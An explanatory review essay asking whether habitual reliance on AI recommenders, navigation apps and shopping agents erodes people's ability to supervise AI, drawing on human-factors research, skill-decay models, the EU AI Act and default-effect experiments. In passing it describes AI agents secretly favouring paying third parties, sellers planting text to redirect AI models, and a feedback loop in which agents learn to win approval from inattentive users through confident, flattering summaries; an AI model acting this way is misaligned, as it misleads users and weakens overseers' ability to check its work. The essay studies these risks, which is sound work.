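# Does everyday reliance on AI recommendations weaken people's ability to supervise AI?

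## What is delegated and what supervising AI requires

People increasingly let software settle small decisions, such as which road to take, what to listen to, which product to buy and how to answer a message. A *recommender*, in the broad sense, is any system that ranks, suggests or preselects options for a person, from a video feed to a chatbot. *Delegation* means letting a system make, or largely settle, a choice one would otherwise have made oneself. Lawmakers and companies rely on people to supervise AI, which means catching its mistakes and stopping it when it goes wrong. Whether the habit of delegating weakens the ability to supervise is a question for both psychology and human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the evidence comes from professionals such as doctors and pilots, and does not automatically apply to someone choosing a film.

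On an invented but ordinary day, a driver follows a navigation app's route to work while a music service picks the playlist. At lunch the driver tells a shopping agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, to reorder washing powder, and it finds a seller and pays. In the evening a mail program drafts a reply to a plumber's quote, and the driver sends it. Any of these tools could begin to serve someone else's aims. The route might pass a retail park that pays the app's maker for traffic, or the playlist might favour tracks that cost the service less. The washing powder might come from a seller who embellished the product data, or the draft might accept the quote a little too readily because the plumber is a partner of the mail company.

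The driver would notice the detour only with a rough idea of how long the other road takes at that hour. Noticing the washing powder would require remembering the usual price and having some reason to look at the receipt. The draft is the easiest to check because the words are on the screen, provided the driver reads them before sending. The playlist is the hardest because the driver may like the cheaper tracks.

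In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal hands a task to an agent whose motives differ and who may withhold information. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero apply this problem to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They think most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change as agents come to act for many different users and companies. Outside parties can also steer an agent. In *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify predict that sellers will compete to have agents choose their products by inflating product data and planting text that redirects the AI model. They list as an open problem how to tell real quality from paid influence in data that only machines read. Their forecast is about incentives, and they don't measure how often such manipulation happens.

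### Ranking, preselecting, advising and acting

A *ranking* system puts options in order and leaves the lower-ranked ones visible. A *preselecting* system sets a default that stands unless the person changes it, as when the next video starts by itself. An *advising* system recommends an option and waits for the person to respond. An *acting* system carries out the choice.

These differences roughly match an older scheme by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises. The scheme divides automation into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A ranked feed mainly automates gathering and sorting information. Advice and preselection also automate part of the decision, and a shopping agent covers all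 four functions. Each leaves a supervisor a different amount to inspect. Someone scanning a ranked list sees the lower-ranked options, while the user of a shopping agent may see only a receipt. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes agents that handle a purchase from search to payment and compare goods across several platforms, which gives them information about the market that any single platform may lack. The agent's user may also lack that information.

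People can, however, delegate work without giving up control. At the lowest level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user is in charge of all planning, and an agent that proposes an action must wait for approval before executing it. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should make the consequential decisions. The number of tasks someone delegates is therefore a poor measure of how much control they have lost.

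### What makes a choice easy to hand over

Abdollahpouri and colleagues place decisions on a "delegation spectrum" according to three properties. The first is whether the person can state the preference in advance. Someone booking a flight can ask for "under $500, nonstop, arriving before 6pm", but people often discover what they want in a wedding outfit only by looking at some. The second is whether a machine can check the outcome. An agent can verify a battery's voltage but not whether a novel will move its reader. The third is how large and reversible the consequences are. In their account, delegation works best when preferences are explicit, outcomes are easy to check and stakes are low. The table gives five of their examples.

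| Decision | Preference can be stated | Outcome can be checked | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Find a sister's birthday present | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Choose something to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

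The ratings are judgements in a position paper, not experimental results, and some are a little odd. Health insurance gets more delegation than an evening's film despite much higher stakes, which suggests that the first two properties mostly determine the ratings. Tomašev and colleagues arrive at similar criteria from an engineering perspective. They also distinguish reversible actions, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, which matters for the plumber's reply.

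The spectrum is also about which choices people can *safely* hand over, and these may differ from the choices they do hand over. Choosing a film sits near the human end because only the viewer can tell whether the film was good. Yet the stakes are so low that the viewer has little reason to resist whatever starts playing. Many everyday recommendations involve choices like this, where an error is hard to establish and hardly worth looking for.

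Recommendations about taste, such as playlists, can't be checked against an external standard. By contrast, when an AI tool misses a haemorrhage on a head scan, a senior radiologist can re-read the scan, and the patient's later course may show whether the tool was wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, such as a gap between the system's output and a valid external benchmark. For a playlist, the nearest substitute for such a benchmark is what the listener would have chosen unaided, but months of listening to the service's suggestions may have changed that.

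An AI recommendation can be wrong in several ways even when there is no single right answer. The system might ignore an explicit request, which anyone can check. It might offer something the person would reject after reflection, or favour a third party without disclosing it. A person can still enjoy the result of undisclosed favouritism, so satisfaction is weak evidence that the system is working in that person's interest. Error rates from studies of diagnosis, where a right answer exists, cannot simply be applied to such choices.

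### Five parts of oversight capacity

*Oversight capacity* is a person's ability to notice that an AI system is wrong or working against their aims, to judge what should happen instead, and to act on that judgment. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues build on these with more detailed preconditions for monitoring and intervening. Dividing oversight capacity into five parts makes it easier to ask what delegation might weaken.

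A supervisor first needs knowledge of the task, such as the driver's knowledge of the roads, because without it they have nothing to compare the output with. Sterz and colleagues give the example of physicians, who spot a system's wrong diagnoses more readily when they have substantial expertise in the disease.

Supervision also requires sustained attention, since even an expert will miss an error if they have stopped looking. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that their mind inevitably wanders. Gaube and colleagues likewise note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Everyday recommendations, such as playlists, don't involve long monitoring shifts, so the problem there is more often that people never start checking.

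The supervisor must also be aware of the system's current state and goal, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would change. Much of this awareness depends on things outside the person's control. If a company hides the fact that payment affects a ranking, even an alert and knowledgeable user may see no sign of it, so failing to notice does not prove that the user's ability to supervise has weakened.

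People need to recognize when they don't know something in order to decide whether to check further or ask someone else. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as part of trust calibration, which means matching one's trust in a system to its real ability, and they include an accurate view of one's own ability. They also note that AI models' answers tend to be overconfident even when factually wrong, so a confident tone is a bad guide to when checking is needed.

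Finally, supervisors need both the willingness and the authority to override the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* points out that a critic may identify a problem without having any authority to stop the workflow. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, and of overseers who let a bad output stand because overriding it would mean filing a report they could not easily justify. In everyday use, people rarely lack authority, since anyone may skip a song or ignore a route, but a habit of accepting recommendations could plausibly erode their willingness to override them.

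A larger difference between the two settings is how people become overseers. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally", in which an organisation assigns people to the role and trains them for it. Nobody has assigned or trained the driver, who is both the user and the only overseer. Everyday choices are therefore not oversight in the professional sense, but they may form the habits and maintain the knowledge that people bring to it.

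### The four-step claim

The worry about delegation is really a chain of four statements:

1. People accept what the recommender offers.
2. They then miss its errors.
3. Their unaided skill declines.
4. The loss carries over to supervising AI.

Each needs its own evidence, and researchers have separate names for the mechanisms involved.

The *default effect* is people's tendency to end up with the option that applies if they do nothing. It can come from inertia, or from a reasonable guess that whoever set the default knew best. The term describes only people's acceptance of the default, which does no harm when the default is good.

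*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Because a person shows automation bias only when the machine is wrong, agreeing with an AI is not by itself a sign of it.

*Complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Some relaxation is rational, as Sterz and colleagues acknowledge, because attention spent on a reliable system can't be spent elsewhere. When nothing bad happens for a while, this relaxation can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

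*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Cognitive offloading*, the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task, may lead to deskilling, but people often offload work without losing any skill they wanted to keep. Whether deskilling weakens supervision depends mainly on whether people who lose the ability to do a task also lose the ability to judge the work.

*Failure to learn* differs from deskilling because the person never had the skill, as the system did the work from the start. For example, a driver who has always used navigation has never built a mental map. In education, *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) proposes asking whether delegation has left students able to understand, defend and revise what they submit. A study that compares people's performance before and after they adopt AI can detect deskilling but will miss failure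 to learn, because there was no earlier skill to measure.

Experiments on defaults and usage records from platforms provide evidence about whether people accept AI recommendations, although usage records seldom show whether people should have accepted them. To find out whether people miss errors, researchers can run a *seeded-error test*, planting known errors among a system's outputs and counting how many the reviewer catches. A *withdrawal test* measures unaided skill by having people work without the AI after a period of using it. Field studies of professionals also provide evidence about unaided skill. Surveys and case reports can address any part of the chain, but surveys mostly record what people believe about themselves, and case reports mostly describe what happened once.

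Whether a loss of skill carries over to supervising AI is the least tested part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated. The same chapter mentions the argument that weaker decision-making skills could impair human oversight of AI in critical sectors, but lists this among possibilities that remain "highly speculative". The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues much more confidently that oversight decays as AI improves, because competence comes from practice and the AI now gets the practice. Its main example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them. The article asks when such a lawyer would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission, but it gives no measurement of any lawyer who did.

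The mechanism is still plausible, and versions of it go back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who lose practice may lose the ability to perform tasks "or judge them accurately". But judging a task doesn't always require being able to perform it. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook, and a manager who delegates the arithmetic may have more time to ask whether the budget makes sense. If delegation works like that, skill at the task could decline while supervision stayed the same or improved. Evidence of skill loss alone would therefore not show whether supervision had weakened.

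### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written some of these requirements into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, among other fields listed by the National Law Review. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the text calls automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications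 of singling it out.

Most of the five parts of oversight capacity have some counterpart in that list. Knowledge of the task is the least well covered, because the list does not require that the overseer can still do the work unaided or has kept in practice. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since a person can know about the bias and still succumb to it.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The driver's playlist, washing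 powder and drafted reply are outside the high-risk fields, so Article 14 will not set a standard for supervising them.

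## Theory: how delegation could weaken or strengthen supervision

Most theories of how delegation affects supervision go back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and cockpits. Bainbridge asked what happens to the operators of an industrial process when a computer takes over its normal running and they stay on for emergencies. Later writers have applied similar reasoning to AI agents, recommenders and whole societies. Others think delegation should improve supervision.

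### The ironies of automation

According to Bainbridge, designers may see the operator as unreliable and so automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that watching it does not exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has lately only watched may perform like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. People learn how a process works mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of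 the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators. Later generations would never have acquired those skills, so their problem would be a failure to learn rather than deskilling.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but someone who must suddenly take over from a computer doesn't have that time. Operators also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual from people who have become less skilled through lack of practice.

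Even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper problem is that the company asks the operator to check the computer's decisions, even though it installed the computer to make those decisions better or faster than the operator can. The operator can only judge at some "meta-level" whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, and suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

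She supports these steps with scattered studies of operators and pilots, but she did not follow the same people before and after automation. Some of the steps matter less in everyday life. Having to take over suddenly is a minor worry for a driver whose navigation app fails, because the driver can pull over and think. The loss of knowledge and the problem of checking apply more directly. Nobody can listen to a music service's whole catalogue to check the ranking, so the listener, like the operator, can only decide whether the playlist seems acceptable.

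### AI agents and the training loop

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents and argues that overseeing them makes people worse at oversight. The user of an agent has to oversee it while trying to get something done. The agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

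Its main addition to the older argument is that inattentive supervisors can change the machine they supervise. A bored plant operator does not change how the controller works, but AI companies commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. An alert user reads a plan and may refuse it, while a tired one approves it because the explanation is fluent. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes, training will favour whatever wins approval from tired people, such as confident summaries, simplified plans and fewer interruptions. Those features make the next plan harder to scrutinise, so the next round of feedback is worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the approval developers can measure differs from the correct, well-examined action they want.

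Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and do not report any observation of the full cycle. They cite research on one of its links, which found that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. The loop's strength depends on how much user approval reaches training. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards AI-generated feedback, and treat this as a further reason to doubt that humans can correct the systems. But the same change should also weaken the loop, since fewer careless approvals would reach training.

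One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This reply is fair for agents but weaker for ordinary recommenders, which mostly offer things that the user can look at and refuse. But everyday products may be more exposed to the training loop than professional ones, because they collect clicks and ratings from huge numbers of people whose judgement no one reviews.

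### Recommenders that shape the choices they learn from

Recommenders had this kind of loop before AI agents existed. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes how users' choices supply the data for training the recommender, which then influences their next choices. Suppose a music service plays slow piano pieces late in the evening and the listener lets them run. The service records the plays and offers more piano. Its records are the same whether the listener loves the piano or was washing up and didn't reach for the phone.

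The listener's taste may also change, which would make the recommender hard to judge. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) scored simulated recommendations by both users' final preferences and their original ones. A recommender with no penalty for shifting preferences scored 7.49 by the final preferences and −0.08 by the original ones. A version with such a penalty scored 5.28 by the final preferences and 6.21 by the original ones. If asked at the end, users of the first system would be more satisfied than users of the second, even though it had served them badly by their original standards. The comparison doesn't settle which standard should count, since people also acquire new tastes that they are glad to have.

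In the simulations of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, feedback widened the range of products that individual shoppers bought, while demand across all shoppers became more concentrated. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (2025) describes an earlier model in which recommendations made a user's opinions more extreme, and the more extreme opinions then raised engagement. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. All of these results depend on how the modellers assume people respond to recommendations.

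If such shifts happen outside simulations, the listener can't rely on their own taste to judge the playlist, and a test of their musical knowledge or alertness would not reveal the problem.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about the economy, culture and the state. The paper argues that people keep these systems roughly in line with human interests both explicitly, by voting, boycotting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because companies and governments need people's labour and thought to function. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because thousands of people earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the shopper earns money too.

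As AI replaces human work and decisions, both kinds of influence weaken. The systems can then drift away from what people want, and if they already contain bad incentives, AI may pursue those more effectively than humans did. Problems in one system spread to the others, for example when economic power is used to gain political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose all influence over outcomes, which they would regard as an existential catastrophe even if no AI ever seized power.

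Most of this argument concerns people's leverage, not their psychology. People could keep excellent judgement and still lose control because institutions no longer needed their cooperation. They would lose one part of oversight capacity, the authority to override. The argument addresses skill only where Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment". When people and firms expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human ability to do it, sometimes well before the AI is ready. That would produce failure to learn across a whole society.

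The paper mentions product recommendation as one of a small number of economic choices that people have already delegated, but it is a minor part of the argument. Someone who lets an app choose the washing powder is still spending their own money, so sellers still depend on that person having an income. Everyday delegation would matter more if shopping agents kept buying from bad sellers, because consumer choice is one of the explicit controls in the argument. The larger steps concern labour and institutional decisions, and each is a conditional claim about what could happen.

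### Autonomy surrender and preference inversion

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of "autonomy surrender", in which people give up independence in small exchanges they barely notice, such as accepting a route or a suggested sentence. The theory distinguishes two things that might suffer. "State bandwidth" is whether a person is actively evaluating or passively receiving at the moment. It changes over minutes or hours, and a quiet period without AI output can restore it. "Structural capacity" is the person's underlying competence, which erodes over weeks to years and returns only with practice. A pause before an important approval would therefore help with state bandwidth but do almost nothing for structural capacity.

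The theory includes a "surrender threshold", beyond which people find it disproportionately hard to resume a task on their own. In advanced cases they reach "preference inversion", a term Margondai and colleagues reserve for someone who prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. Under the theory, people delegate rationally if they prefer the AI for its advantages and either still have the skill or know what they have lost.

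Suppose three drivers all like their navigation app. The first could still get across town with a paper map. The second could not, but knows it and thinks the trade-off was a good one. The third could not either, but insists that they could manage without the app. Only the third shows preference inversion, so heavy use of AI and a strong liking for it are weak evidence of it by themselves. The third driver is also the most worrying supervisor, because someone who overrates their own knowledge of the roads has no reason to look for help when the app goes wrong.

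The definition is easier to apply to navigation than to taste, because a researcher can set a standard for crossing town unaided, but it's hard to say what would count as failing to choose a film unaided.

The threshold is a hypothesis without data so far. Margondai and colleagues say it would be refuted if unaided performance declined in a straight line as people delegated more. Researchers would have to look at individuals, because averaging people whose performance drops sharply at different points can produce a smooth line. They also accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but worry that an emergency may not leave time to relearn.

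### A small model of skill and practice

A simple equation shows how the amount of delegation might affect skill. The numbers here are for illustration and are not estimates of anything. Let *s* be a person's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full mastery, and let *d* be the share of choices they delegate. Skill changes at the rate

*a*(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − *b·d·s*

The first term is learning. The person practises on the undelegated share, 1 − *d*, and closes part of the remaining gap, 1 − *s*, at a speed set by *a*. The second term is forgetting, which is faster when they delegate more and when they have more to lose. Skill stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

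*s\** = *a*(1 − *d*) / (*a*(1 − *d*) + *b·d*)

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) derives the same resting point for a learner who delegates a fixed share of tasks. For a given share, the resting point depends only on the ratio of forgetting to learning. The middle column of the table uses *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.02, so learning is five times as fast as forgetting. The last column uses the default setting in the paper's illustrations, where forgetting is twice as fast as learning.

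| Share delegated | Settled skill, learning five times as fast | Settled skill, forgetting twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the middle column, delegating half of all choices reduces skill only slightly, and most of the loss comes as delegation nears 100%. Going from 90% to 99% delegation reduces skill more than going from zero to 50%. A person who does 10% of the tasks unaided ends up with about seven times the skill of someone who does 1%. On these assumptions, a driver could keep a useful knowledge of the roads by ignoring the app on one trip in ten. In the last column, the same amount of practice preserves almost no skill. Advice about occasional practice therefore depends on how quickly people forget the skill, which the model can't be used to estimate.

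The decline can also be slow. With the middle column's values, when someone goes from delegating half of their choices to delegating 99%, their skill eventually falls from 0.83 to 0.05, but the first half of that fall takes about 33 periods of unspecified length. After ten periods their skill is still near 0.69, so a short experiment could miss most of the loss.

People don't usually decide in advance how much to delegate, though. In Huang and Vishnoi's full model, they delegate more whenever the AI's work appears better than their own. They eventually settle into being either skilled and delegating little or unskilled and delegating everything, and a small difference in starting skill or reliance can decide which. More people end up unskilled when the AI is more capable or when they overrate it. In everyday matters of taste, where nobody grades the results, people may judge the AI's work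 better largely because it saves them effort.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar equation but assume that people need some skill to learn more. In their simulations with a highly capable AI, skill settles at 0.16 without required practice, at 0.22 when people must do 10% of tasks unaided, at 0.31 with 20% and at 0.42 with 30%. Each additional 10% adds more skill than the last, whereas in the small model the first bit of practice adds the most. In these models some practice is better than none, but they differ on whether a little is enough. Park and colleagues caution that current evidence supports the decay rates in their model but not its thresholds.

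Some regulators already require practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes similar rules now in force in the US. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days. Both rules require practice but don't directly measure whether the person can still catch an error. Everyday choices have no equivalent rule, so people practise only if they choose to.

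### Why weaker oversight need not mean more harm

Even if delegation erodes people's ability to catch errors, fewer errors may get through, because the AI may have improved in the meantime. For example, an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would make 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and an overseer who catches 60% of them would miss 20. A better AI that is wrong 1% of the time would make 10 errors, and an overseer so out of practice that they catch only 20% of them would miss 8.

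Suppose either system later starts to fail 20% of the time. The practised overseer then misses errors in 8% of decisions, and the unpractised one in 16%. The second arrangement therefore lets through twice as many errors, although it was safer before the failure rate rose.

Which arrangement is better overall depends on how much of the time the system is failing. With these figures, the second lets through more errors on average only if the system is failing more than about 13% of the time. If an uncaught error did ten times as much damage during a failure, the break-even point would drop to about 1.5%. The calculation assumes that overseers catch the same share of errors whether or not the system is failing, but a failing system might make errors that anyone would notice, or unfamiliar ones that even a practised overseer would miss.

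Gan and Gan reach a similar result with a more detailed model, in which an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. In their simulations, an organisation with the best of three checkers misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for one with the worst. While the checker is out of action, the organisation that relied on the best checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the one that relied on the worst. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of its errors, but still finds it cheapest to stop routine practice when the checker is good enough.

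*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that uses AI. As the AI becomes more reliable, workers need their skill less often and get fewer chances to use it. In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance lowers long-run skill, but productivity can fall only if skill decays quickly enough.

Gan and Gan show why an organisation that plans to retrain people after a failure begins may act too late. If people lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they must start with about 1.37 times the capability they will need.

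For everyday choices, a better system with a weaker overseer is often preferable to a worse system with a stronger one. A bad playlist does no lasting damage, and a driver on a poor route loses a few minutes. This could change if a widely used shopping agent began to favour certain sellers, because the failure would affect millions of people at once and few of them would be comparing prices.

### Whether the loss carries over

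All these models concern skill at the delegated task. The fourth step of the four-step claim links that skill to supervising AI in general, and it faces a serious objection. Psychologists who study learning distinguish near transfer, in which practice helps with similar tasks, from far transfer, in which it helps with tasks that have little in common with the original. They seldom find far transfer. Practice at chess, for example, mostly makes people better at chess. Someone who stops choosing their own films may therefore lose no skill they would need to supervise a coding agent or a medical AI.

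In the philosophy paper *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that AI support can reduce a person's autonomy in the domain where the AI helps while leaving it intact elsewhere. For example, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may still judge insurance policies well.

The objection is much weaker when people supervise the same task they delegate. A driver who no longer knows the roads is worse at supervising the navigation app. The four-step claim is most plausible in this narrow case and becomes less plausible the more the two tasks differ.

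Its defenders can reply that a habit may spread from one domain to another even if a skill does not. Accepting a playlist, a route or an agent's request for permission involves seeing a suggestion and letting it stand, and someone who does this dozens of times a day might come to do it by reflex. Low confidence could spread in a similar way. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish losing the ability to judge from losing confidence in one's own judgement, and they argue that people with less confidence may hesitate to reject an AI's suggestion when they should. They apply this within a single domain and do not claim that low confidence about films would carry over to medicine. Bainbridge also observed that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

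Habits also depend on circumstances. A person who never questions a playlist may read every line before approving a bank transfer, because the stakes and the screen are different. The two accounts make different predictions. If people lose skill, they should supervise worse mainly on the delegated task and similar ones, and only practice should repair the loss. If people acquire a habit of deferring, they should accept bad advice even in fields they know well, and a warning or a reason to care should help quickly. Experiments on deferring to wrong advice can test part of this, but showing that everyday use created the habit would require following people for much longer.

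### Delegation as a division of labour

The opposing theory starts from the fact that nobody has time to supervise everything. In this view, sensible people hand over choices that are frequent, low-stakes and easy to reverse, such as which route to take or which detergent to buy. They keep the decisions about what to aim for and what to do when something unusual happens, and accept losing some routine skill in exchange for better judgement.

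Buijsman and colleagues accept much of this. They think that a programmer's loss of unaided coding ability may not be a problem if the programmer writes better code with the AI, and that people often depend on technology for one task to gain autonomy in pursuing higher-level goals. They worry more about people losing control over decisions and values. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, similarly argue that human work should move towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems. They report that this shift appears in experiments but so far barely in labour-market data.

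That paper, by the same group that proposed autonomy surrender, also collects evidence against a general decline. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills, though these students still had teachers who made them do mathematics. A third meta-analysis, covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This finding is less relevant, and could partly reflect healthier people using more technology. Neither finding concerns systems that make the whole decision, and the paper leaves open whether generative AI will follow the earlier pattern.

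Bainbridge's own paper also provides some support. She cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made all the decisions and then had to check the computer as well, so partial delegation can be worse than none. In another study she cites, pilots reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think about other things. But they reported less planning in abnormal environmental conditions, which they had delegated to the autopilot.

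In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) suggest, mainly with soldiers in mind, treating practical judgement as a finite resource. They describe it as the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it. If judgement is finite, using it on trivial choices wastes it. However, psychologists have not reliably replicated the older finding that self-control runs down with use, as Margondai and colleagues acknowledge, so the case for delegating trivial choices is safer if it rests on shortage of time. Wood and Rebera also think that good judgement comes from experience and training, which raises the question of where people will get that experience if they delegate the easier cases.

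The two theories disagree mainly about whether people can judge goals and exceptions without first-hand knowledge of routine work. If they can, they can delegate the routine and become better supervisors. Bainbridge thought they often could not, because operators learn how a process behaves by running it, and because automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. The answer probably varies by task. A diner can judge soup without having cooked, but a doctor who has read few normal scans may struggle to recognise an abnormal one.

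Delegation must also leave people with tasks of their own. Park and colleagues model a person with two skills who delegates one, puts all the time saved into the other, and ends up with modestly higher total skill. When the AI becomes good at both tasks, the person delegates both and both skills collapse. This collapse depends on the assumption that people delegate whatever the AI does better, so someone who kept doing a task for its own sake would avoid it.

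At work, an employer can assign the time that AI saves to checking and planning. Nobody does this for a driver using a navigation app. The driver will probably spend the freed attention on something like a podcast, which doesn't contribute to supervision. Experiments can test whether people use freed attention for higher-level control.

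## Experiments on defaults and recommended options

The first step of the four-step claim is that people accept what a recommender offers. Psychologists began testing a similar idea well before AI assistants existed, by changing which option people get if they do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard example, an organ-donor form. The form can tell people to tick a box if they want to be donors, or to tick it if they *don't*. Sign-up rates are in the high nineties in countries that use the second wording and far lower in countries that use the first.

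### Three reasons people keep a default

Keeping a default saves effort because people can check whether it is good enough without comparing it with the other options. A default can also look like an endorsement, because people assume that whoever set it thinks it is the best choice. Finally, it can become a reference point, as people treat the default as something they already have and notice the losses from switching more than the gains.

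All three could affect a driver whose navigation app highlights one of three routes. Tapping another route takes effort, the app presumably has traffic data, and the other two routes look like detours from the highlighted one.

Only endorsement involves any judgement of the recommender. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Those people were supervising in a basic way, by considering the source's motives. Someone who keeps a default to save effort has not judged the source and may not notice if its motives change.

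### How much defaults change choices

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons where people made a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake by about 27 percentage points. If 40 people in 100 would tick a box to get something, about 67 would get it if the box were already ticked. On the simplest reading, the other 73 would choose the same thing on either form, so the default effect is large, but most people's choices don't depend on the default.

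Effects varied widely around this average. The default significantly increased uptake in 46 of the comparisons, made no significant difference in ten, and reduced uptake in two. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other choices, and apparently smaller ones on environmental decisions. Effects did not differ reliably between field experiments and laboratory studies, which is some reason to expect similar effects in everyday shopping. But many of the best-known defaults concern one-off decisions such as pensions and organ donation, whereas a music service makes suggestions all day.

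Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design involved each of the three mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like endorsements or the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few studies varied how hard it was to switch. Real institutions do vary this. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

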